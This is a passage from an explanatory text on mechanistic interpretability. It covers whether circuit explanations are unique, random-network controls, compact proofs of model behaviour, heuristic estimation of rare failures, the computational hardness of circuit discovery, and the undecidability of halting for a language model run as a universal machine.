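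Results on new inputs depend heavily on how much those inputs differ from the ones used to find the alignment. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiments, the non-linear maps worked on test examples they hadn't been trained on, even when the language model had random weights. But IIA was low when the test sentences used only new names, so testing on new sentences with familiar names would not have revealed the problem. Wu and colleagues report that alignments for Alpaca, a language model from 2023, scored around 85% on a simple reasoning task even with inputs unlike those used in the search. That is better evidence than the same score on familiar inputs, but it would be stronger still if an identical search had failed on an untrained copy of the model.

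## Can incompatible explanations pass the same tests?

"OR and not AND" passed all 16 interchange tests on the first XOR network, provided that we read the output with a threshold. A different algorithm passes them too:

count = the number of inputs that are on (0, 1 or 2)

answer = 1 if count is 1, otherwise 0

We can read the count from h1 and h2 together, so that (0, 0) means 0, (1, 0) means 1 and (2, 1) means 2. To swap the count, we copy the values of both units from the source input. The network and the algorithm then both give their outputs for the source input, so they match on all 16 pairs, even without the threshold.

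This test is easy to pass because the swap replaces the whole hidden layer. Any variable that determines the answer would pass, including one that stores the answer itself. The test is harder if we read the count from h1 alone, which also matches it on every input. Copying only h1 from (1, 1) into (0, 0) gives y = 2, but a count of 2 should give 0.

Counting is compatible with "OR and not AND". On the four inputs, the count equals OR + AND, so we can translate either description into the other. The descriptions differ only if we swap h2 by itself. With the base (1, 1) and the source (0, 1), the hidden values become (2, 0). "OR and not AND" predicts an answer of 1, which is correct with the threshold. No count corresponds to (2, 0), so the counting algorithm makes no prediction and isn't wrong about this swap. It describes the same process in less detail, and the two would conflict only if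 we added the claim that the hidden layer stores a single, indivisible count.

Some algorithms with the right output table do fail:

left = 1 if x1 is on and x2 is off, otherwise 0

right = 1 if x2 is on and x1 is off, otherwise 0

answer = 1 if left or right is 1, otherwise 0

Suppose we replace the value of "right" with its value from the source (0, 0). Under the algorithm, the answer should change to 0 for the base (0, 1) but stay at 1 for the base (1, 0). The network has the same hidden values for both bases, so the same swap must give the same output for both, whichever units we align with "right". The network therefore can't be running this algorithm.

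Two explanations conflict if they predict different results for the same intervention on the network. Explanations at different levels of detail, or of different behaviours, need not conflict.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data are consistent with only one value of it. For example, the outputs of a ReLU network can identify the product of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, but not the two weights separately. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests.

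### Every explanation of a tiny network

Researchers often write about "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if there could be only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to try every candidate. Their main example, trained on XOR, has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They searched for explanations of this network in two ways.

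The circuit-first search ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted and kept those that always gave the right answer. It then looked for ways to label each unit in these perfect circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A labelling was valid if the labels fitted the units' activations and each label followed from the labels one layer earlier.

The algorithm-first search started with logical formulas for XOR and looked for groups of units that matched a formula's variables in every interchange test. Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas on this network.

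| Question | What the searches found |
|---|---|
| Which part of the network does the task? | 85 perfect circuits |
| What does each circuit compute? | 536 valid labellings per circuit on average, 45,543 in total |
| Which algorithm does the network match? | Both of the formulas they tried |
| Where in the network is the algorithm? | 159 perfect alignments for the two formulas |

Uniqueness failed at all four points. There are many labellings because a unit can have more than two values, while a logic gate has only two. In our XOR network, h1 is 0, 1 or 2. It is OR if we count it as "on" above 0.5, and AND if we count it as "on" above 1.5. Only OR works, because h2 is already AND. If h1 were AND too, (0, 0) and (0, 1) would have the same labels but different outputs. A network with more units leaves more freedom in choosing the labels.

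Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings of one circuit in another network of the same shape. In 12 of them, one unit in the first layer stands for "not both inputs are on" and another stands for "neither input is on". In the other 12, these two labels are swapped.

These two sets of labellings conflict. Suppose we run the network on (0, 0) but give the first of these units its value from (0, 1). If the unit stands for "not both", the answer should stay at 0, because "not both" is true for both inputs. If it stands for "neither", the answer should change to 1, because "neither" is true for (0, 0) but false for (0, 1). A single swap would rule out at least 12 of the 24 labellings. The circuit-first search accepted all 24 because it checked only the activations that ordinary inputs produce.

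The algorithm-first search does use swaps, and in this network only 4 of the 56 formulas for XOR passed. These four aren't all rivals, since one amounts to "not both, and at least one" and another to "not (both or neither)", which is the same statement rewritten.

Counting perfect circuits also overstates the disagreement, because one circuit can contain another. If we add a unit with an outgoing weight of 0 to our XOR network, the circuits with and without it are both perfect, but they explain the network's answer in the same way. The labellings with exchanged roles are a more serious problem, because they apply to the same circuit and can't both be right.

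#### Size and training

Méloux and colleagues then varied the number of units in each hidden layer from two to five. The median number of labelled circuits per network rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to about 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which a search found nothing. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. The true circuit counts must be higher, because the search skipped the largest circuits to save time.

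Training a network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. With three units in each layer, the number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and then levelled off. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall, because a network that computes more gates should use its units more efficiently. Noise in the training inputs reduced the number of perfect circuits but increased the total number of labellings, and it made no significant difference to the number of alignments.

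A language model is much larger than these networks but also does many more tasks, so we can't tell from the toy results which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues tried one larger network, which had 784 inputs and distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, it can continue into any of those 3,209. But the part they searched was about as small as the toy networks, so this is weak evidence about the effect of scale.

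### Circuits and features in larger models

Nobody can try every circuit in a language model, but there are reasons to expect alternatives there too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a proof that several circuits with few connections in common can be faithful to the same behaviour. This is because a large network has so many possible sets of connections that some of them add up to nearly the same result. Suppose, for example, that four connections add 5, 4, 3 and 2 to the score of the right answer, and the network gives that answer if its score is above 6. The circuit with the 5 and the 2 scores 7, and so does the circuit with the 4 and the 3. Either circuit is enough on its own, although the full network uses all four connections.

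Experiments on real models have given conflicting results about how much the alternative explanations differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different structures but identical functions in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven analysis choices and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples used in the analysis with others that mean the same can produce a substantially different circuit.

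If two circuits do the same job, they may be parallel routes, and a researcher who reports only one has given an incomplete account but not a false one. Circuits that do different jobs are more worrying, because the published claim then depends on how the researcher set up the analysis.

Alternative explanations are also more common for some answers than for others. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

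Several circuits for one task don't always conflict. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that a model may use different mechanisms for different examples of what people call one task. It groups examples with similar computations and looks for a separate circuit for each group. These circuits are compatible because they explain the model's behaviour on different inputs. Similarly, the path through h1 is a circuit for three rows of the XOR table, and the whole network is a circuit for all four.

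Other differences between explanations come from the size of the components in the circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of large components, such as whole MLP layers, with circuits made of single neurons. The large-component circuits were consistent across inputs but looked much the same for unrelated tasks, while the neuron circuits were specific to a task but varied from input to input.

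#### Unstable features

Circuits built from learned features can also vary because the features come from a separately trained network. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 result that individual features can differ between sparse autoencoders trained independently, while the subspaces they occupy stay the same. For example, we could describe the XOR network's hidden layer using h1 and h2, or using h1 − h2 and h2. These descriptions share only one direction, but they cover the same plane and we can convert either into the other.

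Researchers can also find a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on how they set up the autoencoder. Williams and colleagues discuss this as feature splitting. A feature for "animal" in a small dictionary might become separate features for "dog", "cat" and "horse" in a larger one.

This limits what one training run can establish, but it doesn't show that features are unreal. A claim that some subspace carries information about animals could hold in a second run even if a claim about one particular feature didn't.

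### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that apparently responded to the emotions in the pictures. When so many places are tested, some will seem to respond by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for that.

Méloux and others draw a parallel with neural networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). They list methods that have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, including probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear alignments are another example. These networks were untrained, so there was no learned mechanism to find.

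As a safeguard, the paper proposes a test that treats random networks as the control group:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Give the same architecture random weights, apply the same method and record the score again. Do this B times.
3. Count the random networks that scored at least as high as the trained one, and calculate

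p = (1 + that number) / (B + 1)

A small p means random networks rarely do as well. If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual cutoff of 0.05, because 1/21 is about 0.048.

The researchers tried this on BERT, an older language model, with probes that separate positive film reviews from negative ones. In every layer, the probe did much better than guessing, but it did not do significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When they probed for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers.

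The researchers also probed a small Pythia model for the latitude and longitude of places. A probe on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer, explained about 45% of the variation in location. When they kept the embeddings but randomised everything after them, a probe at the last layer still explained 38%. Probes on the trained layers did better, and the difference was clearly significant by the end of the model. Training those layers had therefore added some spatial information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

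Besides random weights, researchers can use controls that shuffle the labels, randomise a single block of layers, or take a checkpoint from early in training. Each rules out a different alternative. But two conflicting explanations of a trained network could both outperform every control of this kind, so researchers can't choose between them using controls alone.

### Experiments that separate rivals

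*The Dead Salmons* also gives a small example where the right experiment does distinguish between competing explanations. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two hidden units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. There are four possible circuits, and anything a circuit leaves out is set to 0.

| | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
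|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without interventions, three circuits match the network perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the circuit with both, which is the correct one, and leaves A and B tied. No reasonable preference could break that tie, because swapping A and B doesn't change the network. The interventions in the last two columns show which circuit is correct. If the circuit were A alone, setting B to 1 would make no difference, but it changes the output.

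*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a general definition. Let q be a test, such as an input with or without an intervention, and let D measure the difference between two results. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over q of D(network's result on q, e's prediction for q)

An explanation is identifiable if no other explanation has an equally low error. If the tests are interchange interventions, and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, then the error L is 1 minus the interchange accuracy.

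If at least one explanation is perfect, adding tests can only shrink the set of perfect explanations, and dropping tests can only enlarge it. A researcher therefore can't make an explanation unique by dropping them. Someone could still choose tests or candidates that favour a particular explanation, so the paper recommends that researchers report those choices. If several explanations remain tied, they should report all of them instead of picking one.

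The table also suggests which tests could be decisive. A faithfulness test intervenes on the parts a circuit leaves out, but here it only sets B to 0, and "A alone" passes because A can still do the task. Setting B to 1 in the full network provides the evidence against "A alone". For rival labellings of one unit, such as "not both" and "neither", the best test uses a value that is on under one labelling and off under the other.

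Larger interventions aren't necessarily better at telling rival circuits apart. In a network with tanh units, a total input of 3 gives an activation of 0.995 and a total input of 30 gives 1.000, so pushing values far outside their normal range can make rival circuits look the same. Unusual values can also activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, as in Makelov and colleagues' illusion.

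In a network with only two hidden units, the interventions to try are easy to identify. In a large network, a backup pathway may matter only for certain inputs, and *The Dead Salmons* treats finding the right interventions there as an open problem.

### One explanation, many, or whatever works

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the explanation implicit in a trained network, which they call its ur-explanation, is unique. They adapt Putnam's "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, the view that successful theories are roughly true and that the things they describe, such as electrons, exist. According to Putnam, the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument twice:

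1. Trained networks make extraordinarily accurate predictions about new data. This would be a miracle if their internal representations didn't correspond, at least roughly, to real structure in the world. So a network already contains an explanation.
2. Suppose that a researcher's explanation accurately predicts the activations at every layer, and that these activations pass causal tests for being representations. This would be a miracle if the researcher's explanation weren't close to the network's own.

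They conclude that ur-explanations are well defined and unique, but neither step of their argument shows uniqueness. The second step also depends on wrong explanations rarely succeeding, and in Méloux and colleagues' networks conflicting explanations routinely succeeded. If thousands of labellings pass a test, passing it is weak evidence that any one of them is correct.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi could fairly reply that their test is stricter, because it requires an explanation to match the activations at every layer. They also admit that the statistical tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak. But one of their own examples still shows the danger. They suggest that Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition, the clock algorithm, might be faithful in their sense. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later found that the activations of similar networks form a disc, whereas the clock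 algorithm predicts a circle.

The complete trace of a network's arithmetic is arguably unique, but a useful explanation has to leave things out, and there is more than one way to do that. A realist can still argue that some explanations are false because the network responds to each intervention in only one way. But to find the true algorithm, a realist needs evidence that rules out the alternatives, so identifiability matters at least as much for realism as for the other views.

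Williams and colleagues reject the search for what they call the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one, and the best level depends on what they want to know. Similarly, a researcher who wants to control a model's outputs might divide the model differently from one who wants to detect deception. On this view, feature splitting looks like a failure only if one assumes that there is a correct number of features.

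This fits much of the evidence, including the two algorithms for the XOR network, the features that change while their subspace stays the same, and the circuits made of layers or neurons. It doesn't fit the units labelled "not both" and "neither", because those labellings describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail and predict different answers. Williams and colleagues wouldn't have to accept both labellings, because they judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. At least one of the labellings would fail that standard when someone did the swap.

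A pragmatist might ask only whether an explanation lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues present this standard as a serious option, and they read Wu and colleagues' defence of alignment search partly in this way. The standard works well for someone who only wants to predict outputs on ordinary inputs. In the network with two copying units, that person can use A, B or both, and has no reason to prefer one.

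Control is more demanding. Someone who believes the circuit is A alone will expect the output to stay at 0 once A is removed, but B will keep the network working. So a pragmatist who plans to intervene has to care about the same conflicts as a realist, but only where they affect the interventions.

*The Dead Salmons* takes a mostly pragmatic position and denies that a network has a single correct explanation. But once a researcher has chosen the tests, the permitted explanations and the measure of error, there is a fact about which explanation does best. Claims that an explanation is useful also need a control. If an explanation helps people steer a model, a researcher should check whether an explanation taken from a random network would have helped as much.

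## Can behaviour be proved from the parameters?

Faithfulness scores come from a sample of inputs, so they can't rule out failures on untested inputs. But if a complete base fixes a network's output for every input, someone could in principle derive a claim about all inputs from that base. The simplest method is brute force: run the network on every input and write down the results, which takes four lines for the XOR network.

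A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible ten-token prompts. A computer that ran a billion billion of them every second would take more than 200 billion times the age of the universe to run them all.

A proof can be much shorter if it deals with many inputs at once. Suppose the inputs to the original XOR network can be any real numbers, so that nobody could list them. Write s for x1 + x2:

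If s ≤ 0, both hidden units are off and y = 0.

If 0 ≤ s ≤ 1, only h1 is on and y = s.

If s ≥ 1, both are on and y = s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s.

So y is never greater than 1. Three cases cover infinitely many inputs because there are only three on-off patterns to consider. But n hidden units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, so this kind of proof also becomes impractical for a large network unless we know more about how it works.

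### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network's mechanism can shorten a proof about it. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP layer, and about 8,300 parameters. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences, so they could test each transformer on all of them and compare their proofs with its true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

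The networks find the largest number by attending to it and copying it. Adding 1 to a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 12 times as much as 38.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that calculates a number from a network's weights. The second is a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy, for any network with this architecture. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves a minimum accuracy for that network. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how much arithmetic the program does.

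| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of adding up effects | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. In the sequence (12, 40, 7, 25), for example, 40 is the largest number and 25 is in the last position, from which the network gives its answer. Gross and colleagues show that the network must get this sequence right if it gets certain simpler ones right, such as (12, 40, 12, 25) and (7, 40, 7, 25). The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. The proof is called cubic because the amount of checking grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

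Sub-cubic proofs save more work by examining parts of the network separately and assuming the worst about each. This can loosen the resulting bound, as the XOR network shows. On its four inputs, h1 is 0, 1 or 2 and h2 is 0 or 1, so y = h1 − 2·h2 must be between −2 and 2. This range is correct but not very useful, since y is always 0 or 1. If we add that h2 is 1 when h1 is 2 and 0 otherwise, we get the exact answer again. This extra fact is the part of the mechanism that the sentence "h2 detects that both inputs are on and cancels the signal" was meant to convey.

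Gross and colleagues call the worst-case assumption a pessimal ablation because it sets whatever an explanation leaves out to the most harmful values, rather than to zero or an average. An explanation that leaves out something important therefore gives a poor bound.

They also found some direct evidence that better explanations give better bounds. Several of the sub-cubic proofs assume that the attention a number gets depends only on its size. Among the 151 networks, those where this assumption was closer to true had tighter bounds from proofs of the same length. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, how closely the assumption held accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

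#### Errors with no structure

The assumption about size is very nearly right in all the networks. The part of the attention calculation it captures is about 620 times as large as the next largest part, so we might expect to be able to leave the rest out of a proof.

This works if the program multiplies out the matrices involved and measures what is left over. To save that work, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix separately. The proof then had to assume that the small errors in the matrices combined in the worst possible way. This made the limit on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proven accuracy was worthless.

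Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1 in size. But a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for a total of 1. The problem gets worse with many layers, because each layer can magnify the errors from the layer before.

Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors stay small. If they are right, better interpretability wouldn't fix the problem, because there would be no such reason to find. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical ones, which would mean giving up on proof.

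#### How far the proofs reach

Gross and colleagues repeated the exercise on 604 more networks that find the largest number in sequences of other lengths. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any mechanistic explanation, because a more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound and a simpler one should give a shorter proof. However, the networks in the original study have one layer and a few thousand parameters, and Gross and colleagues leave larger models, and any with MLP layers, to future work.

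A proof also needs a formal definition of success, which is easy to write for "outputs the largest of four numbers" but not for "never misleads the user". The 95.3% bound on average accuracy still allows wrong answers on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and it doesn't identify which ones.

### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on estimates that don't need proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, proposed heuristic arguments as a third option alongside interpretability and formal verification. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity from the structure of a calculation. It treats the parts as independent unless there is a reason not to, and anyone who finds a connection between them can revise the estimate. For 100 errors of size 0.01 and unknown sign, it would put the size of the total at about 0.1,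 rather than the worst case of 1.

We can estimate the average output of the XOR network in this way, without running it on anything:

1. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. If the inputs are independent, x1 + x2 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5.
2. Pretend that this sum follows a bell curve. The average of h1 is then about 1.025. The bias of h2 shifts the curve down by 1, which gives h2 an average of about 0.282.
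3. The estimated average output is 1.025 − 2 × 0.282, or about 0.46.

The true average is 0.5. The estimate is slightly wrong because the sum can only be 0, 1 or 2 and doesn't follow a bell curve. The calculation doesn't show how large the error is, which is the main difference from a proof.

In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center calls estimates like this mechanistic, and contrasts them with estimates from random samples. Suppose a network gives 0 or 1 for each of 2ⁿ inputs, and a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because there is no reason yet to think that the outputs for those 100 inputs are evidence about the rest. This seems perverse, but if the network really does output 1 every time, ARC expects there to be a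 short explanation of why, and an estimator with that explanation would give 1.

ARC is mainly interested in rare disasters. Suppose an AI system's output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three chances separately and multiplying them would take only about three million. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes using heuristic arguments in this way.

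The three conditions might not be independent. If one unusual kind of input triggers all of them, the true chance could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The estimate accounts for this connection only if the explanation includes it, and a heuristic argument can't guarantee that it does.

#### Random networks, wide and deep

*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports the clearest success so far from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The task is to estimate the average output of a ReLU network with random weights when its inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve. ARC's method passes an approximate description of the activations from layer to layer, much as we did for the XOR network, but tracks more than the mean and variance.

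On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, ARC's method beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets. In some cases it matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events. Sampling N inputs provides almost no information about an event with a probability far below 1/N, but with a similar amount of arithmetic, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

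In practice the method often took longer than sampling, because ARC hadn't tuned it to run fast on real hardware. ARC also compared it with the simplest kind of sampling, rather than with more advanced kinds that deliberately look for rare events. A bigger limitation is that ARC's methods "break down as the depth grows", according to its announcement of the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest to improve on these results. The contest has moved from networks with 8 layers to ones with 32, with prizes of more than $150,000, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*.

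Most importantly, these networks are untrained, so they don't do anything anyone would want explained. Training creates the kind of structure that the method ignores. ARC proposes giving the estimator "advice" about that structure, updated at every step of training, but hasn't worked out how to do this in general. ARC says it would be "a major research breakthrough" for a mechanistic estimate to match sampling on a 432-parameter model from *AlgZoo*, its collection of small trained models.

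ARC nevertheless conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of parameters, that lets a mechanistic estimator do as well as sampling in the same time. This is roughly its "matching sampling principle". The full version requires good estimates for randomly chosen questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could simply state the average output. The principle isn't fully formal, because ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic".

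ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture is, roughly, that if a network has a property too striking to be chance, there is an explanation for it that a computer can check efficiently. To test this, we need to know what to expect by chance. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes as a baseline a class of random networks whose outputs are nearly independent.

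ARC is looking for explanations that computers can use, which may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wouldn't count these as explanations, since they don't help anyone understand the network. But if ARC succeeded, people who don't understand a model could still estimate how often it will fail, so predicting behaviour from the parameters doesn't necessarily require human-readable circuits.

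### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Compact proofs do need a mechanism that people have already found, and finding one may be hard in itself. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied how the difficulty grows with the size of the network. Their networks have layers of ReLU units and a yes-or-no output, and a circuit is any subset of the neurons with the connections between them. They consider two questions:

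The local problem is to decide, given a network, one input and a number u, whether some circuit of at most u neurons gives the same output as the network on that input.

Global: is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output on every possible input?

A network of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets, so nobody could try them all. But this doesn't settle the matter, because a list of 100 names can be put in far more orders than that and a computer still sorts it instantly. The real issue is whether there is a shortcut, and computer scientists have a set of terms for this:

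- An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n² or n³. A problem with such an algorithm is tractable.
- NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for everything in NP. Almost all computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. NP-complete problems are NP-hard and also in NP.
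- A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the explosive growth depends only on one feature, such as the number of layers, so that the problem is manageable when that feature is small. If a problem is W[1]-hard for some feature, there is probably no algorithm of this kind.

Both circuit questions are NP-hard. One proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether a social network contains k people who are all friends with each other. Adolfi and colleagues show how to turn any social network into a neural network with one neuron per person, one per friendship and two more. The neural network has a small enough circuit exactly when such a group of friends exists. For three mutual friends, the circuit has eight neurons: three for the people, three for the friendships and the two extra ones. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore give a fast method for finding groups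 of mutual friends, and nobody knows of one.

Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in a shallow network, and so is finding one that is nearly the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under the usual assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or one as close to the minimum as we like in percentage terms. The second result leaves open whether an algorithm could guarantee, say, a circuit at most ten times the minimum size. The problem is also hard for algorithms that use chance or are allowed to fail on a few cases.

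Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended the analysis to many of the things that circuit researchers look for. These are some of the results for a single input or a fixed list of inputs:

| What the researcher wants | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output alone | NP-complete |
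| At most u neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete |
| At most k neurons that produce a chosen output when patched | NP-complete |
| At most k neurons that include at least one from every sufficient circuit | NP-hard |
| Whether the output survives the loss of any k neurons from a chosen group | Hard in general, but fixed-parameter tractable if the group is small |
| A sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be essential to it | Polynomial time |
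| Neurons that are active on one list of inputs and not on another | Polynomial time |

The smallest sets of neurons to ablate or patch are also hard to approximate in all the senses above. Counting the sufficient circuits, as Méloux and colleagues did for their tiny networks, is at least as hard as finding one.

The second-last task in the table is tractable because removing neurons one at a time from the whole network is enough to solve it. The whole network gives the right output and an empty one presumably doesn't, so at some point removing a single neuron must make the output wrong. The circuit just before that removal still gives the right output, and that neuron is essential to it. On the input (0, 1), for example, removing h2 from the XOR network leaves y at 1, and then removing h1 changes it to 0. So h1 is an essential part of a circuit without h2. In a larger network, though, the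 circuit might still contain any number of useless neurons.

According to Adolfi and colleagues, a popular automatic method does roughly this when it deletes components one by one. They think this explains why such methods find interesting circuits that are often too large or don't work on other inputs.

The global question is harder than the local one. A researcher can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it, but checking every input this way again requires brute force. Local questions can be translated into logic problems that existing software handles well in practice, but Adolfi and colleagues say this isn't possible for the global version.

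#### Are trained networks easier?

NP-hardness means that no fast algorithm works for every network, including those built to encode other hard problems. The networks people train could still be easy to analyse, because training might produce regular structures that make circuits easy to find. Similarly, many real timetables are easy to arrange, although timetabling in general is NP-hard.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but say that the evidence so far is against it. They cite experiments in which circuit-finding methods disagree with each other or find circuits that aren't faithful. This evidence is fairly weak, because such disagreements have other causes. Miller and colleagues, for instance, got very different scores for the same circuit by changing the type of ablation. Adolfi and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that anyone who relies on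 helpful structure should identify it, so that algorithms can use it.

ARC is more optimistic about trained networks. It suggests that each training step could update an explanation along with the network, with total computation similar to that of training itself. The friendship networks don't count against this idea, because they weren't produced by training. But ARC hasn't shown how to do it.

The theorems are also mostly about the smallest circuit, but researchers can often use a larger one. Wang and colleagues didn't prove that 26 was the smallest number of heads that could do the indirect-object task, and their explanation would hardly be worse if 25 were enough. But a circuit with thousands of useless neurons wouldn't explain much.

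### Questions that no method can answer

Brute force would eventually solve these problems, however hard they are, because the networks are finite and so are the lists of inputs and circuits to try. This no longer holds if a language model can generate text forever with unlimited memory.

A computer is universal if it can run any program, given enough time and memory. The standard model of such a computer is a universal Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini showed in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro can act as a universal Turing machine without any change to its weights.

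Schuurmans and colleagues used a simpler machine, called a Lag system, as an intermediate step. A Lag system reads the first few symbols of a string, adds one or more symbols to the end according to a rule, and deletes the first symbol. For example, if the string is 101 and the rule for "10" is to write 1, the next string is 011. Symbols added to the end eventually reach the front, so the string can serve as memory. They proved that a Lag system with 2,027 rules can simulate a particular universal Turing machine, then wrote a single prompt with which Gemini applied all 2,027 rules correctly.

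The result depends on these conditions:

1. The model is deterministic. It always chooses the highest-scoring token, with any random seeds fixed. (Server load must not change its answers either.)
2. The model reads the string through a window of fixed length, which moves forward by one symbol at each step.
3. Each output goes at the end of the whole string, even when the window is far from the end. Ordinary chatbots don't work this way.
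4. The model can write two symbols in a single step when a rule requires it.
5. There is no limit on the length of the string or the number of steps.

Whether such a system will ever stop is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 result about programs. Suppose some program D could always tell whether a program will stop. We could then write a program P that runs D on P itself and does the opposite of what D predicts, running for ever if D predicts that P will stop and stopping if D predicts that it won't. D is wrong about P, so no such D can exist. Since Gemini under these conditions can imitate any program, a method that could always tell whether Gemini will stop could also tell whether any program will stop, so no such method can exist either.

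Each step is still determined, and anyone can run the system to see what it does in its first million steps. Many starting strings are also easy to analyse. But no single method works for all of them, even for someone who knows every parameter.

If we drop some of the conditions, the question becomes decidable again. In ordinary generation, a model with a fixed window chooses each token based only on the last N tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of ten, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible windows, so a deterministic model must either stop or repeat a window within that many steps. Once it repeats one, it loops forever. If the model follows Schuurmans and colleagues' scheme but writes only one symbol per step, the string never grows, so the number of possible strings is finite too. Real computers also have finite memory, so strictly speaking none of them is universal. Even so,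 nobody could run a model for 10⁴⁷ steps to find out whether it stops.

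## Are large networks too complex for circuit explanations?

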